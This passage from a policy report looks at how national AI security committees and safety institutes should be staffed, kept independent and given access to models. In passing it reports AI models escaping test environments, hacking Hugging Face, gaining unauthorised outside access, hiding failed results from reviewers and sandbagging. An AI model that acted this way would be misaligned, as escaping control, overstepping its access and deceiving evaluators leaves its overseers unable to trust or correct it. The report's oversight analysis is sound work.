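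The committee's members control budgets and forces, and the law gives them a clear list of questions. For an international agreement, the most important absence is the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who handles the department's relations with foreign governments. One question is how AI will affect the commanders who run military operations, but the law does not reserve a seat for any of them, and it does not provide for members from other departments. Michael could connect the committee to the White House task force because he holds the research post.

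The Pentagon's AI office, which holds one of the named seats, became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies to adopt his preferred term (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office probably won't lose its seat because of the new name, but a treaty or charter would be safer if it described each seat by its function.

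### Britain's Cabinet committee and China's commissions

Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair the AI Cabinet Committee that he announced in November 2026. The decisions of British Cabinet committees bind the whole government, which gives the new committee more authority than either American body. Cabinet committees normally consist of ministers, so unless Burnham departs from normal practice, the director of the AI Security Institute will attend as a guest, and outside scientists and opposition politicians will not be members. Burnham could give the institute a standing invitation, as the heads of the intelligence agencies regularly attend the National Security Council, which is also a Cabinet committee.

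The Cabinet Office usually publishes each committee's membership and terms of reference. Other governments can use these to check whether the foreign, defence and economic ministries all have seats.

China's closest equivalents are commissions of the Communist Party. President Xi Jinping heads the Central National Security Commission and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose working office is the Cyberspace Administration. The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, with the science ministry as its office. These bodies can settle disputes between ministries, but the Party does not publish full lists of their members, so a foreign government cannot easily tell whether anyone who tests models has a seat. A treaty could ask each signatory to name the functions its committee covers. Beijing might accept this more readily than a duty to name people.

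### Company representatives and conflicts of interest

Developers know their models better than any ministry does, they have to carry out an order to stop a training run, and they can warn the committee if an order is impossible to obey. But the committee may have to decide whether to report a developer's model to a rival government. A company with a permanent seat would hear about the decision in advance, and it might also learn its competitors' secrets.

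The task force risks this problem by asking the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to assess AI risks. One of the three subjects is "model control and accountability", as Gold reported. The council can have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, as *Trump recruits tech titans for AI advisory council* reported. Sacks, a member of the task force, joined the council earlier in 2026. Even if the council's report is excellent, foreign governments would have good reason to discount any reassurance in it about American developers.

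A government can consult companies through a separate body instead. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Such an organisation could reasonably write technical standards, but it should not decide whether one of its own members has broken a treaty.

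American law restricts conflicts of interest but leaves gaps. It is a crime for a federal official to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or a firm with which they are negotiating a job. Agencies can waive this rule, as the White House did for Sacks's technology investments in 2025. Advisory committees must have a fair balance of views and hold most meetings in public, unless all their members are full-time officials. The ethics laws that cover outside members appointed for their personal expertise largely do not apply to those who formally represent an industry.

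The charter of the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, a Pentagon advisory board, is typical of the lighter requirements. The board closes after two years unless the department renews it, and an official must make sure that members receive appropriate training, such as ethics training. Members learn the rules from this training, but they can still have a financial interest in the board's work.

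Strict rules have a cost, as Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Pay caps, slow hiring and the duty to sell investments make it hard for the government to compete with companies for AI specialists. Mahmood's proposals include a part-time reserve of technologists. That could work if the rules depended on the role, with the strictest ones for people who make decisions and lighter ones for those who only answer technical questions. A committee's charter could include these:

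- Members who take part in decisions, and their spouses, hold no shares in AI developers, chipmakers or cloud companies.
- All members and advisers publish their interests and update them when they change.
- Nobody takes part in a decision about a company that employed them in the previous two years.
- Company staff attend only to give evidence and leave before the discussion.
- The committee publishes every waiver with the reason for it.

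Government members have conflicts of interest too. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments, as Stan reported. He and the other task force leaders have also told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. A company's lawyers might well advise it to write as little as possible in a report that could reach the official investigating it. The simplest remedy would be a rule that limits how the FTC may use these reports or keeps Ferguson from seeing them.

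The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has a different kind of conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If the task force had to judge the safety of an Anthropic model, he would be judging a supplier he had quarrelled with. A committee can't exclude the defence ministry from every decision about its suppliers, but it can require a deputy who had no part in the contract to attend in the minister's place.

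### What the US-Chinese talks show about mismatched members

At the US-China talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. His department was not the one that usually negotiates on technical AI governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration had supporting roles.

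The American delegation wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, while the Chinese delegation treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as both countries had once used climate talks. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls on chips. The talks produced no joint statement and no project.

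Observers disagree about why there was no second meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, whereas the Asia Society analysis blames the lack of technical institutions behind them. Geopolitechs instead attributes the break to the change of government in the US. By its account, both sides described the meeting fairly positively and wanted to keep talking, but after Trump returned to office, his government showed little interest and concentrated on chips. Membership seems to be a better explanation for why the first meeting achieved little than for why there wasn't a second.

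Finance and trade officials took over in 2026. Bessent spoke for the United States, and the September dialogue took place within the trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng had led China's side when those consultations began in 2025, which suggests economic officials were in charge in Beijing too. Bessent far outranked the Americans who went to Geneva. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that private companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him as "a sober actor". He had also warned Wiles about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector.

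Bessent had also set a narrower goal in May, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and it suited both governments. By the end of September they had held a dialogue and announced an incident channel, which is more than the Geneva meeting produced. But Trump and Xi also met twice in those months, and their interest may have mattered more than the choice of negotiators.

The new arrangement has a weakness too. A finance minister can't explain why a model evaded a safety test, and a trade negotiator may be tempted to exchange a safety commitment for lower tariffs. Before each round, the two governments could share lists of delegates that describe each person's job. If one side found it was sending three model testers to meet three diplomats, it could still change its delegation.

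### Rank, size and decision rules

Ministers can commit a government but have little time, so many countries let them decide the main questions and leave the rest to their deputies. The US National Security Council has a Deputies Committee for this purpose. LawAI, a legal research group, says the Pentagon's steering committee consists mainly of deputies and under secretaries. People at this level can still give orders, and they have time to read a technical report before the meeting.

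Deputies also help a committee keep its knowledge when members leave, if at least some of the deputies are career officials. By June 2026, Sacks had left his White House post and another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. According to Axios, just one official, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, was said to be carrying on their work inside the White House. To avoid depending on one person, each member should name a career deputy who attends every meeting and receives the same papers. How long members serve and who may dismiss them also affect continuity.

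US administrations have set up AI committees of very different sizes. White House (2023) describes an AI council with 28 listed seats, plus anyone else the chair invited. The council ended when Trump revoked the order that created it. An earlier Select Committee on AI, whose charter the privacy group EPIC has published, had ten seats. Its three co-chairs came from science and research agencies, which suited a committee that coordinated research, but the State Department had no seat.

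A council of 28 is too large to handle an emergency, though it can make sure that every ministry hears about a new policy before it is made public. A sensible compromise is a core of five to seven members who can meet within an hour, with a larger group for less urgent work. The core should include the institute's director, because ministers are most likely to leave out the technical adviser when they are in a hurry.

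Very small groups attract suspicion about who chose them. Two senators criticised the composition of a three-member AI task force at the US Federal Reserve (Roland, *Warsh's US Fed AI task force draws fire over his picks*, 2026). The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, replied that the panel was merely advisory and that its recommendations would go through 19 policymakers. That addresses the concern about formal power, but the choice of advisers still matters because those policymakers will start from the evidence and options that three people selected.

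A committee also needs a rule for settling disagreements. If every member must agree, an economic ministry can block action against a national company. A majority vote avoids this, but five ministries could outvote the only one that understands the danger. In British Cabinet committees, the chair usually sums up the discussion and ministers accept the result, which works as long as the chair is impartial. For urgent warnings, a deadline is safer. If the committee hasn't decided within 12 hours, for example, the institute's finding could go straight to the minister with the legal power to order a halt.

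Security clearance can change who takes part. Background checks often take months, and scientists who have lived or worked abroad may wait longest. The other members will probably stop consulting an expert who can't read the classified evidence. A government should therefore clear several outside scientists before it needs them. When it refuses someone, it should also give its reasons to an independent reviewer, because a minister could otherwise use the clearance process to remove a critic.

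### Signs of a badly composed committee

A full list of members can hide an empty seat. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that deep cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in the American government's ability to oversee AI. An official whose agency has lost its specialists can attend every meeting and have nothing to contribute. Other Parties, auditors and journalists can look for more specific signs:

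- Ministers send substitutes who cannot commit their ministries to anything.
- The institute presents its findings and then has to leave before the discussion.
- Several members have worked for or invested in the same developer, and the minutes never record anyone stepping aside.
- The only technical advice comes from companies that the decision affects.
- The official who negotiates with other governments isn't a member and doesn't see the minutes.
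- Members learn about incidents from the press before the committee tells them.
- A seat stays vacant for months, or its holder also fills two others.

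## Protecting the body's independence

A committee or institute with the right members can still fail if someone outside it can dictate or suppress its findings. *Functional independence* is a body's ability to reach and report findings without instructions from the government or the companies it examines, even if it is part of a ministry. Treaties often require an "independent" body without specifying whom it should be independent of. Ministers, companies and security services apply pressure in different ways, so a protection against one may not work against the others.

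### Who might apply pressure

Ministers can delay a report, rewrite it or replace its author. Companies control access to their models, supply much of the evidence, and may later offer testers jobs. Security services decide which facts are secret and who may read them, so they can keep an awkward finding from the public by classifying it.

An AI security committee cannot be independent of ministers, because its members are ministers or people who answer to them, and its job is to decide what the government will do. It can be independent of companies if it has strict rules on shareholdings and past employers. Independence from the security services is harder, because they need seats on the committee. But someone from outside the services can chair the meetings, and members can read the institute's test results themselves instead of an intelligence summary.

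A research and testing institute can reach its findings independently of all three, even though ministers still decide its size and, broadly, its purpose.

| Independence from | AI security committee | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | No | Yes, in its methods, findings and reports |
| Companies | Yes, with strict conflict-of-interest rules | Only partly, until the law guarantees access to models |
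| Security services | Partly; they hold seats but need not lead | Yes in its findings, though the services still control secret evidence |

Ministers can reasonably set a national authority's general policy, but they shouldn't decide whether a particular company has broken the rules. Many countries treat their public prosecutors this way.

A treaty should require that the national AI security committee receive the AI safety institute's findings unedited and record its reasons when it acts against them. Requiring the committee itself to be independent would work less well, because no government could comply.

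### Separating regulators from promoters

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994, requires each country to give its nuclear regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Each country must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

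Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a country to separate its regulator's functions from those of bodies that promote nuclear energy, but a government can house both in the same ministry and argue that the separation still works. The article doesn't mention independence. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) do, suggesting that each country explain where its regulator sits in government, whom it reports to, and how it stays independent when it makes safety decisions. If a suggestion appears to extend a country's obligations, however, the convention's wording prevails.

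Countries enforce the convention by reviewing one another's reports at meetings held at least every three years. The debates are confidential, the public summary requires consensus, and the remedy for a disagreement is consultation. A government can ask hard questions about another country's regulator, but nobody can rule that the regulator fails the test.

Japan's experience shows how little such a clause may achieve. Japan was a party to the treaty from the start, yet in 2001 it set up its nuclear safety agency inside the economic ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Ten years of reports and questions did not get the agency moved. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, a commission appointed by parliament found collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with a commission outside the ministry. One failure doesn't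 prove that the clause is useless, because there would be no disaster to investigate where it worked.

An equivalent clause for AI would be valuable mainly because it would be easy to apply. For example, another Party could point out that the American testing centre is tasked with defending companies from foreign rules, and ask who else in the US government does this. To avoid the Japanese problem, the clause should name the functions that a regulator or testing body must not have, such as promoting exports or attracting investment.

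### Inspectors who choose where to go

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) is much more exact. Within a year of joining, each country must have at least one "national preventive mechanism", a body that visits prisons, police cells and other places where people are held against their will. Governments must guarantee its functional independence and the independence of its staff, and provide the resources it needs. The protocol then gives the inspectors specific rights and protections:

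- They can enter every place of detention and choose which ones to visit.
- They can interview anyone they choose in private.
- No official may punish a person or organisation for giving them information, "whether true or false".
- The authorities must examine their recommendations and discuss how to carry them out.
- The government must publish their annual reports.

Later guidance from the United Nations (2016) adds that a state should guarantee and fund the body but "refrain from supervising" it.

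Most of this would apply to AI with few changes. Inspectors would choose which data centre to inspect and interview engineers without a company lawyer present. The protection for people who give false information is broader than the one in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which covers people who report a violation in good faith. An engineer who had misread a training log would not have to prove good faith to be protected from dismissal.

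The protocol also treats national security more strictly than the Council of Europe's AI convention does. A separate UN subcommittee makes its own visits, and a government may object to one only if urgent and compelling grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder, temporarily prevent it. A declared state of emergency is not enough. Countries can't join with reservations, but they may postpone either the UN visits or the national body for up to three years, with a possible two-year extension. An AI treaty could borrow the temporary exception, so that a defence ministry could delay an inspection but not cancel it.

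The duty to respond is weaker, because a government can discuss a recommendation for years and change nothing. If a state refuses to cooperate with the UN subcommittee or to act on its recommendations, the Committee against Torture can make a public statement, but the protocol has no matching sanction for ignoring the national body. National bodies have also continued to have problems with funding and independence. A UN record of one of the subcommittee's meetings describes plans for new guidance that would stress removing obstacles to their independence and funding them properly.

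*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, is the most thorough study of whether such visits work, covering 16 countries over three decades. Independent monitoring was associated with less torture, but police practices in the first hours of detention, such as letting a suspect see a lawyer, mattered more. Bodies that only handled complaints had no measurable effect. For AI, this suggests that inspection rights are worth having but will achieve less than the safety rules developers follow every day. An office that waits for complaints would probably achieve very little.

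### Grading institutions from abroad

The UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993) contains the Paris Principles, the standard for national human rights commissions. The constitution or a law must set out a commission's mandate and composition. The commission needs its own staff and premises, and enough money not to be "subject to financial control which might affect its independence". An official act must fix how long each member serves. Government departments may send representatives, but only as advisers. The commission can take up a subject without permission, obtain the documents it needs and address the public directly.

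The principles don't limit dismissal, so a member appointed for five years could lose the job in the second year unless national law prevents it.

The Paris Principles aren't binding, but other human rights commissions check compliance through the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). Its accreditation committee reviews each institution and makes a recommendation to the alliance's bureau, as GANHRI's *Report, Recommendations, and Decision of the Session of the SCA* (2023) explains. An A means full compliance with the principles and a B means partial compliance. Institutions with an A can speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council and vote in the alliance. A downgrade usually takes effect only after a year, which gives the institution time to improve, but in 2023 the committee recommended suspending one commission's status immediately.

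Nepal's case suggests that the threat of a downgrade can be useful. In late 2022 the committee recommended a B because of how the government had appointed the commission's members, as Adhikari wrote in *The Himalayan Times*. By March 2025 it was recommending that the commission keep its A, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal human rights body set to retain its ‘A’ global ranking* (2025). The alliance deferred the Northern Ireland commission's A in 2021 because of insufficient funding and later confirmed it, according to the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Commission Welcomes ‘A’ Status Accreditation*. Other pressures may have contributed in both places. In October 2025 the committee recommended a B for Iraq's commission, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025).

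India shows how slow the process can be. The committee deferred its decision on India's commission in 2016, gave it an A in 2017, and deferred again in 2023 and 2024. In spring 2025 it recommended a B. The commission challenged the recommendation with the support of its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe (Human Rights Watch, *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA’s downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI*, 2025). The bureau rejected the challenge and sent the case back to the committee. In March 2026 campaigners were still asking the alliance's members to press for reforms (Human Rights Watch, *GANHRI members should sustain pressure for reforms*, 2026). The commission had kept its A in the meantime under the one-year rule.

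There is some statistical evidence that formal protections help. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram concluded that legal safeguards make human rights institutions considerably more effective, even under authoritarian governments. Governments willing to tolerate criticism may also write better laws, but the finding is still evidence that the safeguards themselves have an effect.

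AI safety institutes could grade each other in a similar way. But there are few of them, and most want access to American models, so they might hesitate to give the American centre a B. A panel that included outside scientists would have less to lose by giving a low grade. It would also need to move much faster than the human rights committee, because an AI institute that loses its independence could miss several generations of models in a year.

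### Writing the protections into law

The body needs a founding law first, because its other protections depend on that law. A government that wants to change the body's aims or close it must then argue for doing so in the legislature.

Fixed terms stop a new government from replacing everyone at once, and staggered terms spread the appointments out. How much protection they give depends on their length. If the terms on a board are evenly staggered:

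*appointments by one government = seats × years in office ÷ length of term*

On a seven-member board with six-year terms, a government in office for four years fills an average of 7 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4.67 seats. It therefore appoints four or five members, which is a majority. With ten-year terms the average is 2.8, so the government fills two or three seats and its opponents' appointees still outnumber its own.

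| Length of term | A seat falls vacant every | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 months | All 7 | All 7 |
| 6 years | 10 months | 4 or 5 | All 7 |
| 10 years | 17 months | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 14 years | 24 months | 2 | 4 |

Even with fourteen-year terms, a government that wins a second term can appoint a majority of the members. Early departures further weaken the protection that long terms give. The US Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, so a president would normally fill two in four years. President Trump appointed four new governors in his first term, because some seats were already empty and other governors left early. A law can require replacements to serve only the rest of the original term, but the government still gets an extra appointment. Having others, such as the opposition or a national academy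 of sciences, choose some of the members is a stronger protection. Terms should also be non-renewable, since a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please the minister.

The UN's torture subcommittee, by contrast, staggers its terms mainly to preserve experience. Its members serve four years, and half the seats come up for election every two. That would be poor protection if a single government chose the members, but many countries elect them together.

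A fixed term gives an official little protection unless the law also limits dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into the job. Britain gives much stronger protection to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies. Apart from a few cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment, the prime minister can remove the commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

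Not every country can copy this rule. The US Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies since 2020, so an American government might be unable to honour a treaty clause that forbids such dismissals. A duty to give the legislature notice and written reasons is easier to reconcile with the constitution but also easier to ignore. Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025 without the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

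Other Parties should therefore consider how long directors actually stay in office, as well as the law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) examined both legal independence and the turnover of governors at central banks. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover was a better predictor of inflation.

A separate budget line makes cuts visible. If an institute's money is part of a ministry's general budget, an official can move some of it elsewhere after an unwelcome report and call this an efficiency saving. If the institute has its own line, the legislature has to approve the new figure. Multi-year budgets also help, because the government can't respond to each report by cutting the next year's funding.

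The right to publish needs precise wording. Malta's nuclear safety law lets the regulator inform the public "without needing to obtain clearance from any other body or organisation". An AI institute couldn't have quite as much freedom, because its reports might explain how to build a weapon or break into a bank. Britain's rules for its surveillance commissioner's annual report offer a compromise. The prime minister may leave out passages for reasons such as national security, but must consult the commissioner first and tell Parliament that something is missing. An AI law could add a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the institute may publish everything the government hasn't specifically removed.

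The institute should report to the legislature as well as to its minister. An annual report is enough for routine work, but the director needs the right to request a closed hearing on urgent findings, because a minister who dislikes them is unlikely to arrange one.

### The American institute in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute had almost none of these protections. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in November 2023, without legislation from Congress. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March, NIST removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with the institute, and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

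On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would concentrate on demonstrable risks and foreign models. The institute's leadership, vocabulary, aims and name had all changed in less than five months, and none of these changes required a vote.

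The centre continued its technical work. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published its finding that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

A political appointee had set the centre's priorities. Even if every finding was correct, the choice of what to test could mislead foreign readers. A treaty should therefore protect an institute's right to choose some of its own tests, and should list the risks it must cover. If loss of control had been on such a list, the administration could not have dropped it from the centre's aims without breaking the treaty.

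An election is a fair reason to let governments change an institute's priorities, provided they do it openly and by law, but it doesn't justify letting them change the findings. Voters had just elected a president who disliked the old institute, and one can argue that unelected researchers shouldn't be able to keep their programme going regardless.

### The British institute's letter

Britain's AI Security Institute has no founding statute either, but its November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham was blunt. The two directors who signed it, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). As AI systems do more of the work of building AI, people may become less able to monitor them just as development speeds up. The prospect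 of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The directors believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

An official who sends a prime minister a warning like this shows some independence of mind, but the warning supported Burnham's policy, and the Prime Minister's Office published the letter on the day he called for an international agreement. A letter that criticised a British ministry's use of AI, or found Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact too weak, would be a harder test of independence.

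That second letter may become harder to write. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in mid-December. If those standards become part of the compact, the institute will be judging its own work. Britain could avoid this by having one group of staff draft the standards and another assess the results, or by inviting another country's institute to do the assessment.

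The letter also bears on the institute's independence from companies, because some of the evidence that AI now does much of the work of AI research comes from developers. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The institute could not have produced that figure on its own. It has still criticised the firms whose consent it needs for testing. Faisal reported that when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being examined.

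### Losing access to secrets, or being ignored

Critics of independent bodies argue that governments share secrets only with people they control. On this view, if an institute can publish what it likes, intelligence agencies will soon stop inviting it to meetings, leaving it independent but without access to important information.

An institute with no legal right to test models can lose access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute, which had usually tested such models before release, until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites an American official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". The official's reason was the companies' nationality, not the institute's freedom to publish,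 so an institute with less freedom would presumably have been treated the same way.

British intelligence agencies must by law give the surveillance commissioner's inspectors the documents they need, and the inspectors work under strict secrecy rules. Security services can therefore accept independent oversight when the law requires it and the overseers can protect secrets. An AI institute could use the same arrangement, with a small security-cleared team for classified work and a larger team that publishes.

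The other half of the objection, that ministers will ignore an independent body, is true and to some extent unavoidable. A government may have good reasons to reject an institute's advice. It might accept a risk because the alternative is worse, or because it knows something about a rival that the testers don't. The institute's findings can still be independent. The institute says how dangerous a model is, ministers decide what to do, and the public can later see whether ministers knew of the danger when they decided.

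Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, works on this principle. It publishes economic forecasts and has no power over taxes or spending. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without letting it publish a forecast. Bond markets fell sharply, and many commentators partly blamed the missing forecast. A 2024 law lets the watchdog assess major tax and spending plans whether or not the chancellor asks.

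An AI institute's founding law should let it start an assessment without a request and send the result to the committee and the legislature on the same day. The institute needs this right more than the budget watchdog did, because markets will react more slowly, if at all, when a minister hides a safety test. Ministers could still overrule the institute's advice, but they could no longer prevent it by failing to ask for it.

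## Giving the body access, staff and money

An institute that can start an assessment without permission still needs access to the model. The developer holds nearly everything the testers need to examine, from unreleased versions to the records of the training run. The testers also need the skill to interpret what they find, secure computers to run the model on, and enough money not to depend on the company for help.

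### What testers can conclude at each level of access

| What the testers can see | What they can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model from outside, as a customer uses it | It can do a dangerous thing, if it does so in a test | Whether better prompting would bring out something worse |
| A version without its safety training | What it could do for someone who got round the safeguards | Whether the safeguards on the public version work |
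| The weights and internal activity | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | What much of the internal activity means |
| Unreleased and half-trained versions | Whether dangerous abilities are growing, while there is time to act | How the final version will behave |
| Training records | How much computing the run used and what data went in | What the model can do |
| The developer's own safety tests | What the company knew, and when | Whether the results are right, unless the testers repeat some |

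Customers and outside testers usually reach a model through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel for sending requests to the developer's computers. If the model writes working code for attacking a water plant, the test shows that it has the ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because a different request might have worked.

The number of tests also limits what a clean result means. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, then with 95 percent confidence:

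*true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n*

A model that passes all of a thousand tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times a day if it handled ten million similar requests daily. The calculation assumes that the model responds to tests as it does to other requests, which is doubtful now that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra often identify requests as possible tests.

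Testers who have a model's weights can read its internal activity or retrain it on a few examples to see what it is capable of. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a study involving the British institute, tested several of these methods. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably work out which ones. Asking questions failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining on correct demonstrations brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A regulator should still use the higher score, because anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model in the same way.

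Training records let officials check whether a company has declared the right amount of computing. For most language models, a good approximation is:

*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It used about 16,000 H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A large run might achieve 40 percent of that, and at that rate the training would take just under 70 days. If the data centre's logs showed the same chips busy for 140 days, the company would have to explain the other 70. The formula covers only the main training run, so officials need separate records for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model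 learns from rewards.

A developer's own test results are useful mainly if they are complete. A company that ran forty tests and handed over only the thirty best results would mislead the institute without stating anything false. The institute should ask for a list of every test the company started, including those it abandoned, and rerun a few that the institute selects.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so any institute can examine those models closely without permission. But the institute still won't see the training records or pre-release versions.

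### Voluntary access, the American order and the EU's powers

Britain's institute and the American centre test models under agreements that the developers can end. A company that trusts the testers may show them more than a law would demand. But the company also decides how long they can test and how deeply they can look. A request from the White House has already interrupted the British institute's access to American models.

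The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the American government's early access to AI models more formal. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets them.

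The order sets no minimum, so a company that offered two days would comply. It doesn't specify whether officials can examine the weights or only send requests. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping design a pathogen would fall outside the definition. The order also rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Outsiders also have trouble finding out how the system works in practice. The legal group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner was still asking who had access to the document.

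The EU has the legal power to inspect AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. According to *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when a company's documents fall short, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act does not make these evaluations a routine step before every release.

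Once the Commission decides to look, it can look very closely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists the kinds of access it may request:

- the API and the company's internal access
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it

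The Commission may request access to everything the company's own employees can access. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, a developer could study the test questions and train its next model to pass.

### What happens when a company refuses

In Britain, a developer that refuses the institute access breaks no law, and the American order contains no penalty for refusing. But the American government can apply pressure in other ways, as it did in June with export controls against Anthropic. A company might therefore cooperate with a "voluntary" request because it fears that officials could use an unrelated law against it. That may get the testers access, but the company has no way to know what it has to provide, or how much.

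In the EU, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €1.2 billion for one with a turnover of €40 billion.

A company can also obstruct a test without refusing it, for example by giving the testers a connection so slow that they finish only a tenth of their work. The EU regulation deals with this by letting the Commission set a deadline and minimum speeds. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if evidence appears to show a breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

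The first use of these powers has been slow. It concerns the OpenAI models that escaped in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies but could open formal investigations that month.

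These were requests for information, the power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the foundation of the enforcement system. A court may have to decide whether the Office could go on to demand the models themselves. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases. The Act's exclusion for research before release may apply, because OpenAI was still testing its models when they escaped.

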